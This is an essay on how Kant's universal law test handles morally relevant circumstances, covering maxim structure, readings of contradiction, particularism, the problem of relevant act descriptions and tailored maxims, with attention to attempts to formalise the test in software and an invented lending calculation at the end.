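# Morally Relevant Circumstances and the Formalisation of Kantian Ethics in Machines

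## Maxims, circumstances and Kant's universal law test

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant set out a test of whether an action is morally permissible. A person states the principle behind the action, imagines a world in which everyone acts on that principle, and checks whether they can will that world without contradiction. If they cannot, the action is wrong. The principle includes a description of the situation in which the person means to act, but any situation has far more features than a principle can mention. Philosophers who defend the test, and logicians and computer scientists who have tried to turn it into a program, therefore need an account of which features belong in the description.

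Kant called the basic rule of morality the categorical imperative, "categorical" because it binds people whatever they want. He held that there is only one such rule, but he stated it in several ways. The Formula of Universal Law says that people may act only on a maxim (Kant's word for the principle behind an action) that they can at the same time will as a universal law. The Humanity formula says that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means"; some philosophers look to this version for an account of which features of a situation matter. O'Neill (1975), in *Acting on Principle*, worked almost entirely with the Formula of Universal Law because it is the most formal version and so the best test of whether a formal rule can guide action at all. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, chose it for a computer logic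 for much the same reason.

### The parts of a maxim

Kant defined a maxim as "the subjective principle for action", meaning the policy on which a particular person acts, as opposed to a law that holds for every rational being. His own examples follow no fixed template, but modern readers have supplied one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* describes a maxim as a resolve to do a type of act A in a type of circumstance C to bring about an end E. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, which encodes the universal law test in proof-checking software, takes the same three parts from O'Neill and writes a maxim as a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". Singh's standard example is "When strapped for cash, falsely promise to repay a loan", with the goal of getting easy money.

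Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, explains what each part of a maxim contributes to the test. The circumstances ("when strapped for cash") determine when the rule applies, and the act ("falsely promise to repay a loan") determines what people then do. Together they make up the rule that everyone follows in the imagined world. The goal ("to get easy money") determines what counts as failure, because a plan can defeat itself only if it has a goal. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, insists on including the goal for a related reason. The test checks whether someone's reason for acting is good enough, so the maxim has to contain that reason.

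Even in this stock example, C can be written in more than one way. In Kant's version, the man resolves to borrow money and make a false promise if he *believes* himself to be short of money. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that a proper maxim names the circumstance itself ("when you are in circumstances C"), not the agent's belief about it. The difference is slight for the false promise, because people who are short of money usually know it.

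### Running the test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lays the test out in four steps, following O'Neill and her teacher, the political philosopher John Rawls. Millgram gives nearly the same sequence under the name "CI-procedure". Piper (2012), in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, accepts Millgram's outline as accurate but rejects the conclusion he goes on to draw.

In the false promise example, the person first writes down the maxim, as above, and then universalises it to "everyone who is strapped for cash falsely promises to repay a loan to get easy money". Kant asks the person to think of this as a law of nature, something people in that position do without fail.

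In the imagined world, lenders have only ever met needy borrowers who do not repay. Kant writes that nobody there would believe that anything had been promised, and that people would "laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense". Lenders would make no loans on the basis of a promise.

Finally, the person imagines acting on the original plan in that world. The borrower still intends to get money by promising to repay it, but in that world such a promise gets no money. So the borrower wills to get a loan by making a promise while also willing a world in which a promise cannot get one. The maxim therefore fails the test, and the borrower may not act on it.

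The false promise is coherent on its own, and people make such promises all the time. The contradiction appears only when the borrower tries to will the maxim together with its universal version. The result does not depend on whether the imagined world would be unpleasant. John Stuart Mill thought it did, and complained that Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences. Korsgaard replies that this reading makes Kant's word "contradiction" meaningless. Defining a rational being as one who opposes bad consequences would give the word a meaning, but it would assume the link between reason and morality that Kant was trying to prove.

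A weaker step in the argument is the one from "everyone lies here" to "nobody believes them". This looks like a claim about human psychology, and Millgram points out that it is often false. Airlines publish schedules they know they cannot keep, yet passengers still plan around them and are still surprised when flights run late. He suggests that a Kantian should treat the step as a claim about what a rational listener ought to believe, which rescues the argument but makes the imagined world somewhat less like the real one. On either reading, the test needs background information that the maxim does not contain.

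### Contradictions in conception and in the will

Kant thought a maxim could fail in two ways. The false promise shows a contradiction in conception, because nobody can even think of its maxim as a universal law without contradiction. Other maxims show a contradiction in the will, because a person can conceive of a world where they are universal laws but cannot will that world.

Kant's example of the latter is a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides that their troubles are not his concern. Kant grants that the human race could survive under a law of universal indifference. But the man will sometimes need help himself, and by willing that law he would deprive himself of any hope of it. In Millgram's examples, someone who wants to move a kitchen table needs another person at the far end, and someone who is lost has to ask a stranger. Any human agent will take up projects that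 need this kind of help, and so cannot consistently will that no one give it.

The way a maxim fails the test determines the kind of duty that follows. A contradiction in conception yields a perfect duty, such as the duty not to make false promises, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A contradiction in the will yields an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others sometimes and to some extent, with some choice about when and whom to help. Kant's arguments for imperfect duties are uneven. For example, he held that nobody can will a world in which people neglect their talents, since a rational being wills the development of all its abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this "hardly convincing", because nobody has time to develop every talent, and rebuilds the argument on the more modest premise that anyone's happiness depends on some people having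 developed some skills.

### Logical and practical contradiction

Korsgaard distinguishes three readings of a contradiction in conception. On the logical reading, the act itself becomes inconceivable. False promising is an example, because a world where it was universal would have no promises, so nobody could make a false one. On the teleological reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as the trust that promises exist to create. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about that purpose and can consistently will to do without it. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on the maxim.

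The false promise fails the universal law test on both the logical and practical readings, and Kant's own sentence fits both, since it says the universal law would make "impossible the promise and the end one might have in making it". The two readings differ on killing. Promising is a convention that enough abuse will end, whereas killing depends only on the laws of nature. Korsgaard's example is a mother who kills children that cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. However many mothers adopt that policy, killing remains possible and the world in which they do it remains conceivable, so there is no contradiction on the logical reading.

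Paul Dietrichson, who first raised a case of this kind, proposed treating it as a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard objects that this method yields wide duties, which the law cannot enforce, whereas the duty not to kill a child is strict and enforceable.

The practical reading can rule out murder by showing that the murderer's goal would be defeated if everyone acted the same way. Suppose the second-choice candidate for a job considers murdering the first choice. Korsgaard argues that wanting a job includes wanting to be secure in it, and if murder were the standard way of getting jobs, the killer would become the next target after taking the post. Olson reasons in the same way that if everyone murdered for money, somebody would murder the new owner for it. Olson and Singh both adopt the practical reading largely for this reason. It lets a formal system use one definition of contradiction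 for acts that rest on a convention and acts that do not, without a special rule for violence.

The practical reading also answers an old objection that the test condemns charity. F. H. Bradley argued that the maxim "succor the poor" undermines itself when everyone obeys it, since soon there are no poor left to help. Korsgaard replies that the maxim's goal was to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that goal.

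The practical reading handles other cases less well. Singh extends it to the sleepless mother by arguing that she must be alive to sleep, and that in a world where mothers kill noisy infants, her own mother might have killed her. This is strained, since she has already survived infancy. Korsgaard concedes that some cases are harder. Someone who kills for revenge wants an immediate result, which universal revenge would not prevent, and the same is true of someone who commits suicide to escape misery. Stapleford (2007) adds in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the practical reading is less faithful to Kant's text than the logical one.

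Korsgaard's best argument for the practical reading rests on Kant's account of means and ends and does not depend on the case of murder. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as they are rational. Willing an end while willing that one's means to it should fail is therefore a practical contradiction, and it is reasonable to expect Kant's test to use the same notion of contradiction. This is a good reason for a formaliser to start from the practical reading, but it does not close the gaps, and a program built on that reading will have trouble condemning the avenger.

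### Changing only the circumstances

Suppose the false promise maxim keeps its act and goal, but its circumstance changes from "when strapped for cash" to "when my name is John Doe". Singh discusses a nearly identical maxim. If it were universalised, everyone called John Doe would make false promises to get easy money. Because few people have that name, lenders would still trust borrowers in general, promises would still secure loans, and John Doe would get his money. The maxim therefore passes the test, though Singh says it plainly ought to fail. John Doe may well be penniless too, in which case both maxims describe his situation accurately and he tells the same lie to the same lender under either one.

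The maxim may fail the test if lenders know the universal law, because they will then turn away anyone who gives that name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that lenders do know the law in its own version of the false promise. But the cheat can easily avoid being turned away by choosing an equally rare circumstance that no lender can see, such as having a great-grandmother born on a ship. Philosophers call a maxim "tailored" when details have been added or removed so that it will pass the test.

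An honest change to a maxim's circumstances can change the result of the test. In a famous example, a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. "Lie in order to be believed" fails the test in the same way as the false promise. But Korsgaard pointed out in a 1986 paper that the murderer is hiding his purpose and assumes the householder does not know it. Adding this to the circumstances changes the result. As *Lying, Deception and Kant* recounts the argument, even if everyone lied in such a case, the murderer would not expect a lie, because he would not expect the householder to know he is a murderer. The lie would still work, so the maxim passes. The argument no longer applies if the murderer announces his intentions; Singh notes that in this case Korsgaard would have the householder refuse to answer.

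John Doe's repaired maxim and the householder's maxim both pass because the person who hears the lie cannot tell that the circumstances hold. Almost anyone would say that a concealed plan to murder is relevant to whether one may lie, and that a borrower's ancestry is irrelevant to whether he may cheat a lender, but the test cannot distinguish the two. In Millgram's statement of it, a person universalises over everyone whose circumstances share "the features you understand to be relevant", so the judgement of relevance comes before the test. Elizabeth Anscombe complained in 1958 that Kant's rule was useless without some stipulation of what may count in constructing a maxim. A program can test only the maxim it receives, so the person or software that writes the circumstance clause may have settled the verdict before the program runs.

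## When a circumstance is morally relevant

A circumstance is morally relevant to an act when it helps to explain why the act is right or wrong, or better or worse than it would otherwise have been. By this definition, the murderer's concealed plan is relevant to the householder's lie, while the borrower's great-grandmother is irrelevant to the borrower's lie. Other circumstances may outweigh a relevant one. For example, the fact that a lie would spare a friend's feelings can count in its favour even if the lie is wrong.

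Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A complete description of a situation, including details such as the colour of everyone's shoelaces, would therefore determine the moral verdict, but few would call that description a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that it would contain a great deal of irrelevant information and would not explain the verdict. It would also fit only one occasion, so it could not serve as a maxim.

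### Aristotle and Aquinas on circumstances

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, lists the particulars of action, the things a person can be mistaken about while acting: who is acting, what they are doing, what or whom they are acting on, sometimes what instrument they are using, for what end, and in what manner (gently or violently, for example). Aristotle needed the list for a theory of excuses, in which someone who acts in ignorance of one of these particulars and later regrets it has acted involuntarily. His examples include Merope, a queen in a lost tragedy who mistakes her son for an enemy, and a person who gives a man a drink to save him and kills him with it.

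Thomas Aquinas took up the list in the thirteenth century in *The Circumstances of Human Acts*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He set it beside seven questions that he credited to Cicero: who, what, where, by what means, why, in what manner and when. Both lists include the agent's end, which the modern (C, A, G) form of a maxim treats as the goal instead of a circumstance. Aquinas defined a circumstance as a condition that is outside the substance of an act but still touches on the act in some way. In a theft, the value of the goods is a circumstance, but the fact that they belong to someone else is not, because without it there is no theft.

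Aquinas also considered the objection that any act has infinitely many accidental features, so no discipline could study them. He agreed that every discipline ignores features that attach to a thing purely by chance, but he denied that these are circumstances, since a circumstance must be "ordered toward" the act. This definition requires relevance but doesn't explain how to recognise it. For a theft, "in a church" and "on the north side of the street" can both be true answers to the question "where?", and the list of questions gives no way to tell which is morally relevant.

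Aquinas drew further distinctions among circumstances in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, a later question of the same work. Some circumstances make no moral difference because they have no bearing on what reason requires. The amount a thief takes makes the theft better or worse but doesn't change what kind of act it is. Taking something from a holy place does change the kind of act, making it sacrilege. Reason has a "special prescription" that one should do no harm in a holy place, so the thief violates two requirements at once. Reason has no such prescription about quantity. Taking a large amount is worse than taking a small one only if the goods belong to someone else, since a farmer who empties his own barn does nothing wrong.

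On this account, the boundary between an act and its circumstances can move. Aquinas thought that natural things have a final form that settles what they are, but that reason can always "proceed further" and include a circumstance in its conception of the act. When someone steals from a church, the holy place is a circumstance of the theft but part of what makes the act sacrilege. Modern maxims are flexible in the same way. "When in a church, steal" and "commit sacrilege" can cover the same deed, with the place stated as a circumstance in the first and included in the act in the second.

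Aquinas also held that an act is good only if it is good in every respect, so a single defect makes it bad. A list that omits one relevant circumstance can therefore make a bad act seem good. His test cannot repair the omission because using it requires already knowing what reason prescribes, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that the holiness of a place matters.

### Reasons, enablers and modifiers

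Aquinas's point about quantity, that some features matter only because others do, has a modern counterpart in the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), which distinguishes several ways a feature can be relevant. Vorobej (2012) sets out Dancy's examples in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*. If a woman is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her, which Dancy calls a "favourer". If I am the only other person around, that fact is an "intensifier", because it strengthens my reason to help without being a reason by itself. If the trouble is all her own fault, that fact is an "attenuator", because it weakens my reason.

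An "enabler" allows something else to be a reason without adding a further reason. Suppose I freely promised to do something. The promise is my reason for doing it, and the absence of force is an enabler, because a forced promise would have given me no reason at all. My ability to do the thing is another enabler. Other features disable a reason. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark would also be offensive, its humour may count for nothing, rather than count for something and be outweighed.

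Philosophers disagree about how much of this classification is needed. Vorobej reduces the four roles to two, favouring and "supplementation". One premise supplements another if it is irrelevant on its own but strengthens the support the other gives. Brad Hooker, Joseph Raz and others combine all these considerations into one large reason, so that the reason is "I freely promised to do this permissible thing, which I am able to do". A drawback is that such a large reason may seldom recur across cases, and people rarely have all of it in mind when they act.

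All of these schemes require the person writing a maxim to include the enablers. Korsgaard wanted a maxim to contain the agent's reason, but people usually leave the enablers out when they state their reasons. "When I have promised to do something, do it" gives the reason correctly, but it also covers promises extracted at gunpoint.

### Relevance and salience

A feature is salient to a person when it strikes them as calling for moral attention, but its relevance does not depend on anyone's attention. Merope did not know that the man in front of her was her son, yet this fact was relevant to whether she should kill him. A borrower's accent may be the first thing a lender notices and still have no bearing on whether to lend.

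In Kantian ethics, it is easy to confuse whether a circumstance is morally relevant with whether someone has noticed it, because people can put into a maxim only what they have noticed. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, quotes Dancy's complaint that the categorical imperative does not act "as a test of whether a consideration is morally relevant". Some Kantians respond by explaining how people notice morally relevant circumstances. Barbara Herman, for example, appeals to "rules of moral salience", which people acquire through their upbringing.

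O'Neill thinks this mistakes the role of noticing. As Vaccarino Bremner reports her view, people who fail to notice bullying cannot consider what to do about it, but those who do notice still have to decide whether to step in, and only that decision is practical judgement. Vaccarino Bremner answers that someone who sees "bullying" and not "teasing" has already made much of the decision. She is right that the word "bullying" already implies a judgement. But a teacher can mistake bullying for teasing, which would be impossible if relevance depended only on what the teacher saw. An account of how people come to notice things therefore still needs an account of which things they ought to notice.

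### Dancy's argument from holism

Dancy doubts that there is any general answer to that question. Vaccarino Bremner quotes a sequence of three judgements that he uses to make the point. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong. If the pain is a lawful punishment for a recognised offence, you are not. If it is a lawful punishment but the court convicted the person unjustly, you are doing something wrong after all. With p for causing pain, r for lawful punishment, s for the unjust conviction and q for wrongdoing, the sequence is:

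p → q
(p & r) → ¬q
(p & r & s) → q

In standard logic, a conditional that holds for p also holds for p together with anything else. If the first line had no exceptions, painful lawful punishment would be wrong, which contradicts the second line. If such punishment exists, all three lines can be true only if the first two include an unstated "other things being equal". Each new fact can overturn the verdict, and nothing in the sequence indicates that the third fact is the last.

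The sequence illustrates what Dancy calls the holism of reasons in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. A feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Dancy starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Reasons for action vary too. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour for someone protesting against the law. Dancy holds that moral reasons work like other reasons. He thinks it would be strange if they did not, since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. A moral principle, as he understands it, picks out a feature that counts the same way wherever it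 appears. He concludes that if reasons need not behave like that, moral thought does not depend on principles. This view is called particularism, and its opponents are called generalists.

The pain sequence alone is weak evidence for holism, because it shows only that the overall verdict changes. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, whose theory of duties (1930) is Dancy's usual target, could accept all three lines. He could say that pain always counts against an act, but that in the second case the justice of the punishment outweighs it, and in the third there is no justice to outweigh it. To rule this out, Dancy needs cases in which a feature stops counting or counts the opposite way. The drug is such a case for belief, and for morality he offers a promise not to keep one's next three promises. *The Shape of Ethics* (Barrish 2018), an undergraduate thesis that Dancy supervised, uses a torturer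 who enjoys his work. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but the torturer's pleasure seems to make the torture worse.

### Listing the exceptions

A generalist can reply by writing the exceptions into the principle. If a promise to do something immoral gives no reason to do it, the principle can cover only promises to do permissible things, and it can also exclude promises made under duress. Dancy objects that this process has no obvious stopping point. Even if it did stop, he argues, the full description would guarantee only that it contains a reason, and the reason itself would still be just the promise.

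The second objection matters for a theory of what reasons are, but much less for someone writing a maxim, who would welcome the guarantee. On the stopping point, *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* is by two generalists, Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, who have argued elsewhere that holism leaves the matter open, because a feature's force can vary according to a rule. They cite Kant, who arguably thought that the prospect of happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing it is consistent with the categorical imperative and counts for nothing otherwise. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". Whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is. If being good simply were being a pleasure free of malice, the corresponding principle would allow for holism and would be no accident.

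Holism, the claim that reasons vary with context, does not establish particularism. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, takes the particularist to make the much stronger claim that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths.

The philosopher Richard Holton keeps moral principles short by suggesting that each contains an implicit "that's it" clause. For example, if an act is a lie, and that's it, then the act is wrong. The clause means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts of the case. All three lines of the pain sequence can then be true without exception, because "that's it" is false of the first line when the pain is a lawful punishment. The difficulty is now knowing when "that's it" is true, which requires knowing that there are no further relevant facts.

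### Features that always count the same way

Generalists can also accept that most features vary from case to case and hold that a few do not. Ross thought that duties such as keeping promises and not causing harm were basic and constant, and that other duties derived from them. On this view, his son's expectation of seeing him today gives Dancy a reason to go to London only if it connects with something basic, such as a promise. Roger Crisp treats the virtues as the constant features, so that an act's being just, honest or generous always counts in its favour. Tsu (2018) notes in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* that Hooker, Piers Rawling and David McNaughton likewise let non-moral features vary and hold the virtue terms constant.

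Dancy answers that it may be considerate to wipe a torturer's brow, but that this is no reason to do it. Crisp can reply that the virtues form a unity, so consideration that serves torture is not the genuine virtue, but Dancy rejects the unity of the virtues. If Crisp's reply succeeds, his list becomes very hard to use, because one must make most of the moral judgement about an act before one can describe it as truly considerate.

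A more useful list would name constant features in plain descriptive terms. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, calls the view that some descriptive features count the same way everywhere while others vary "weak particularism". Crisp's *Ethics without reasons?* suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being is a constant feature, since it always seems to count against an act. Chappell (2005), in *Ethics without Principles*, a review of Dancy's book, gives killing the innocent as another example. If it counts against every act we can imagine that involves it, either this is an astonishing coincidence or there is a rule behind it.

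These are good candidates, and a strict holist has trouble with them. If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and shoelace colour. Dancy answers that pain is a "default" reason, one that counts unless something prevents it, whereas shoelace colour counts only when something makes it relevant. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of drawing this distinction are either implausible or too weak to restore the difference. Even so, the list of constant features would be short, and it would not include the day of the week or the number of people nearby, either of which can decide what someone ought to do.

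### Drawing up a list

If holism is true, a list of morally relevant features can't permanently exclude any feature. The day of the week is irrelevant to most promises, but Barrish points out that it matters if the promise was to do something on Tuesday. Nor can the list mark a feature as always counting for or against an act, except within whatever constant core there may be. Each feature would need its own enablers and disablers, and some of those would need theirs. For example, the unjust conviction cancels the excuse that lawful punishment provided.

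Whether anyone could finish such a list is an open question. McKeever and Ridge argue that practical wisdom requires a complete list to exist. A wise person judges reliably in unfamiliar situations, and they think this is possible only if a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters work in regular ways. The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that they assume too much about how far anyone's practical wisdom extends. McKeever and Ridge's argument, if it succeeds, shows that a complete list exists but doesn't supply any of its entries.

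An incomplete list can still help people decide what to do, even though it does not fully explain what makes acts right or wrong. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith 2006) reports that Dancy allowed that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have. Chappell gives a further reason for keeping the list short. People cannot process all the potentially relevant information before they have to act, so they need considerations that end deliberation ("But that would be murder—end of story"). This is sensible advice for people with limited time, though it will produce some wrong verdicts if holism is true.

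Korsgaard proposes treating principles as "provisionally universal". A person applies the principle to every case of its sort and revises it when an unforeseen case turns up. *Constructivism and particularism* objects that even when a principle needs no revision, someone has to judge that it needs none, and the principle cannot guide that judgement. The same is true of a provisional list of circumstances, which is a problem for anyone who wants a program to apply the list unaided.

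## Many true descriptions of one act, and maxims tailored to pass the test

To check an act against a list of relevant circumstances, a person first has to describe the act, and every act has many true descriptions. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called Kant's rule useless because he never stipulated "what shall count as a relevant description" of an action. Philosophers now call this objection the problem of relevant descriptions. She thought Kant had overlooked the difficulty because his convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him that a lie could have any relevant description other than "a lie".

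Written out in full, the objection has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any act has many true descriptions.
2. Each of these descriptions yields a maxim.
3. Some of the maxims pass the universal law test and others fail it.
4. The test does not determine which of the maxims a person should put through it.
5. So the test does not determine whether the act is permissible.

### The man at the pump

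The usual illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down at a pump, filling the tank that supplies a house with drinking water. He knows that someone has poisoned the source, so he is also poisoning the household. The household includes the leaders of a murderous regime, so he is killing war criminals, along with their families. These are all descriptions of one act, which has many other true descriptions that nobody would bother to give, such as that his arm is casting a shadow on the rockery.

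Vaccarino Bremner uses the case to support the third premise. Everyone can move their arms, so "I am moving my arm" universalises easily, but "I am fatally poisoning the inhabitants of this house" leads to a contradiction. Finding that contradiction requires the practical reading, as it does with other killings. A Kantian would have to say that the poisoner wants to live to enjoy the result, and that he could not count on living if everyone with an enemy poisoned the water. If that argument works, the same arm movement is both permitted and forbidden. *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe* (2025) uses the term "antinomies" for such results, where an action is good under one description and evil under another.

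Two simple rules for combining the verdicts both fail. If an act is permissible whenever at least one true description of it passes, then everything is permissible, since even a poisoning can be truly described as the poisoner moving his arm. If an act is wrong whenever at least one true description fails, then very little is permissible, because most innocent acts have some description under which not everybody could do them successfully. For example, not everybody could succeed in playing tennis at a time when the courts are empty.

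*The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014), a chapter of O'Neill's *Acting on Principle*, traces the trouble to people using a universality test to choose acts when the test applies to principles. If each act fell under exactly one principle, the verdict on the principle would carry over to the act, but each act falls under many. Many principles also cover both wrong and innocent acts, and Derek Parfit based a separate objection about "mixed maxims" on this.

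Anscombe's own account of descriptions implies that Kant could not have solved the problem in premise 4 by adding the missing stipulations, because nobody could complete them. In her example, a grocer delivers the potatoes that a customer ordered. The customer then owes him money unless the circumstances are exceptional, and Anscombe held that one can explain what counts as exceptional only by giving a few varied examples. For any special context, one can imagine a further context that would change its meaning. Whether the delivery creates a debt therefore depends on context, as with Dancy's facts about pain and punishment, even before anyone asks a moral question.

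Anscombe made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill. Mill thought that if an act fell under a single principle supported by utility, such as a rule against theft, one should follow that principle. She wrote that it did not occur to him that acts of murder and theft could be described in other ways. Almost any act that falls under one principle of utility will fall under several, given a suitable description.

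O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, argues that the problem affects more ethical theories than Anscombe admitted. Anscombe contrasted modern theories with an older "Hebrew-Christian ethic" that forbids certain kinds of act, such as killing the innocent, whatever the consequences. But someone who follows that ethic also has to recognise a particular act as a killing of the innocent, when it has many other true descriptions. Only an extreme particularist, who claims to judge acts without using descriptions, could avoid the problem. In *Intention*, Anscombe suggests using the description that would come to mind at once in a report to someone who could not see. O'Neill replies that several descriptions might come to mind, or the wrong one. People who argue about abortion or civil war often accept the same facts but describe them differently.

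O'Neill's point weakens Anscombe's case for preferring the older ethic, but it does not repair Kant's test. A common attempt to repair the test is to deny premise 2. On this view, most of the true descriptions are irrelevant because the test applies only to the maxim on which the agent really acts. O'Neill's own solution takes this form.

### Schumski's diagnosis

In *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions and the Scope of Moral Principles*, Schumski (2017) finds that philosophers disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it, and she blames several misunderstandings. In her view, the problem is that the Formula of Universal Law seems to need an account of moral sensibility (how people pick out the features of a situation that matter), but this account must not make the formula superfluous. She argues that no account can meet both conditions.

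In the pump example, if a theory of sensibility identifies killing the people in the house as the important feature of the man's act, he already knows most of what he needed to know, and the universal law test has little to add. If the theory identifies less than this, he still has to choose between describing his act as "moving my arm" and as "poisoning the household". O'Neill raises the same worry about Barbara Herman's rules of moral salience. Herman says that these rules only alert people to moral danger and impose no duties themselves, but O'Neill asks how much the categorical imperative adds once people have them. She also asks what shows that the rules pick out the right features.

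Schumski traces the problem to an assumption, shared by most readers of Kant, that a principle is universal if and only if it holds for every instance of the type of action it specifies. On that assumption, "do not lie" is universal only if every lie is wrong. Anyone who thinks some lies are permissible must narrow the type of action until no exceptions remain, and to do that they must already know which features make a lie an exception.

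Schumski rejects the assumption. She proposes that the Formula of Universal Law is itself Kant's account of moral sensibility, so no separate account has to come first. She describes this as dissolving the problem rather than solving it. Her proposal would remove the demand for a prior list of relevant features, which is a gain if such a list is impossible, but it makes principles harder to apply. If a principle can be universal without holding for every act of its type, someone who knows that an act is a lie, and that there is a universal principle against lying, cannot yet conclude that the lie is wrong. They also need some way to tell whether the principle holds for this lie.

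### Relevantly similar cases in Singer and Hare

In the twentieth century, Marcus Singer and R. M. Hare both built moral theories on the idea that similar cases should receive similar verdicts. Neither theory depends on Kant's notion of a maxim, but each needs an account of which cases are similar.

Singer, an American philosopher, held in *Generalization in Ethics* (1961) that what is right for one person must be right for every similar person in similar circumstances. He used this to defend arguments such as the claim that nobody ought to stop paying taxes without a special reason, because it would be disastrous if everyone stopped. A man called John Doe might answer that he would exempt only people with his name, which would not be disastrous. Singer could reply that if one man's name exempts him, then anyone's name exempts them. Everybody has a name, so everybody would be exempt, and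 a name therefore can't count as a special reason.

This is a good reply to John Doe, but it depends on treating "is called John Doe" and "is called Jane Roe" as excuses of the same kind. Suppose a surgeon says that she may cut people open because of her profession. A baker has a profession too, but nobody concludes that bakers may also cut people open if surgeons may, and that the surgeon's excuse is therefore empty. Her argument has the same form as John Doe's, but we accept it because being a surgeon is relevant to cutting people open. Singer's principle relies on that judgement of relevance and does not provide it.

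Hare asked people to imagine changing places. Someone who says that John Doe ought to cheat a lender must be willing to say the same about every relevantly similar case, including imaginary cases in which he himself is the lender. Few cheats could sincerely accept that. One imaginary case is enough, so it makes no difference how many John Does there are. Hare's test therefore handles rare names much better than Kant's does.

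The words "relevantly similar" raise the difficulty again. The man at the pump may be able to accept that somebody ought to kill him if he were organising a genocide, but he will find it harder to accept this if he imagines being a child living in that house. Hare could tell him to imagine every position in full. Hare's later work did roughly this by having people weigh all the preferences involved as if they were their own. This settles which features are relevant, because a feature then matters if it affects what people want, but it turns the universality test into a form of utilitarianism. O'Neill concluded in *Acting on Principle* that neither Singer nor Hare had solved the problem.

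### Maxims tailored to pass

The objection so far concerns honest people who are unsure how to describe their actions, but a dishonest person can also choose a description because it passes the test. Sneddon (2011), in *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*, discusses the suspicion that, for any action, anyone can design a maxim guaranteed to pass. He finds the existing replies unsatisfactory but thinks Kant's own ideas can supply a better one.

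The maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some ..." is a false positive, because it passes the test even though the act is wrong. Singh notes that declaring names morally irrelevant could exclude it, but that this requires a definition of morally relevant circumstances. Singh does not offer one, and lists the gap as a limitation for future work to address with heuristics.

Adding details to a maxim does not always help it pass the test. Allen Wood's example is a lying promise made on Tuesday, August 21 to a man named Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. If this became a universal law, everyone who needed money would approach Flitcraft on the same day, and he would soon stop lending. A detail about the liar himself, such as his name, is the kind that lets bad maxims pass, because it reduces the number of people who would be lying.

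### How rare a circumstance has to be

Kant assumed that a universal law of false promising would leave nobody willing to believe a borrower. Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, argues that this does not follow. People would make false promises only when it suited them, so some promises would still be honest. If 20% of promises were deceitful and nobody could tell which, a listener could still be 80% confident in any promise. Even lenders who trusted nobody could lend if they expected a court to recover the money. Sesardić also objects to Rawls's claim that everyone in the imagined world would know about the universal law. Information can be public without everybody having it, and a liar needs only a few people who have not heard it.

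So the question is how many false promises it takes to stop people lending. The following calculation is an original illustration with invented loan terms, and comes from none of the works discussed. Suppose that lenders charge 5% interest, that liars repay nothing, and that everyone else repays in full. Suppose also that birthdays are spread evenly over the calendar, and that lenders do not know when a borrower was born. If a fraction *d* of borrowers default, each unit of money lent returns (1 − *d*) × 1.05 on average. The lender breaks even when this equals 1, so

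*d* = 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8%.

Lending continues while defaults stay below that figure and stops if they remain above it. We can change only the day in the maxim "When I am short of money and was born on such a day, I will falsely promise to repay a loan".

| Birthday named in the maxim | Share of borrowers who default | Lender's gain or loss per 100 lent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Tuesday | 14.3% | −10.00 | Fails |
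| A Tuesday between 1 January and 7 May | 4.98% | −0.23 | Fails |
| A Tuesday between 1 January and 30 April | 4.70% | +0.06 | Passes |
| 29 February | 0.07% | +4.93 | Passes |

If everyone born on a Tuesday makes false promises, lenders lose money and stop lending. The liar then cannot get a loan, so the maxim fails on the practical reading. If only people born on 29 February make them, lenders hardly notice, the liar gets the money, and the maxim passes. Yet the two liars do the same thing to the same lender for the same reason. Stranger still, the verdict in the middle rows depends on whether the maxim includes the first week of May.

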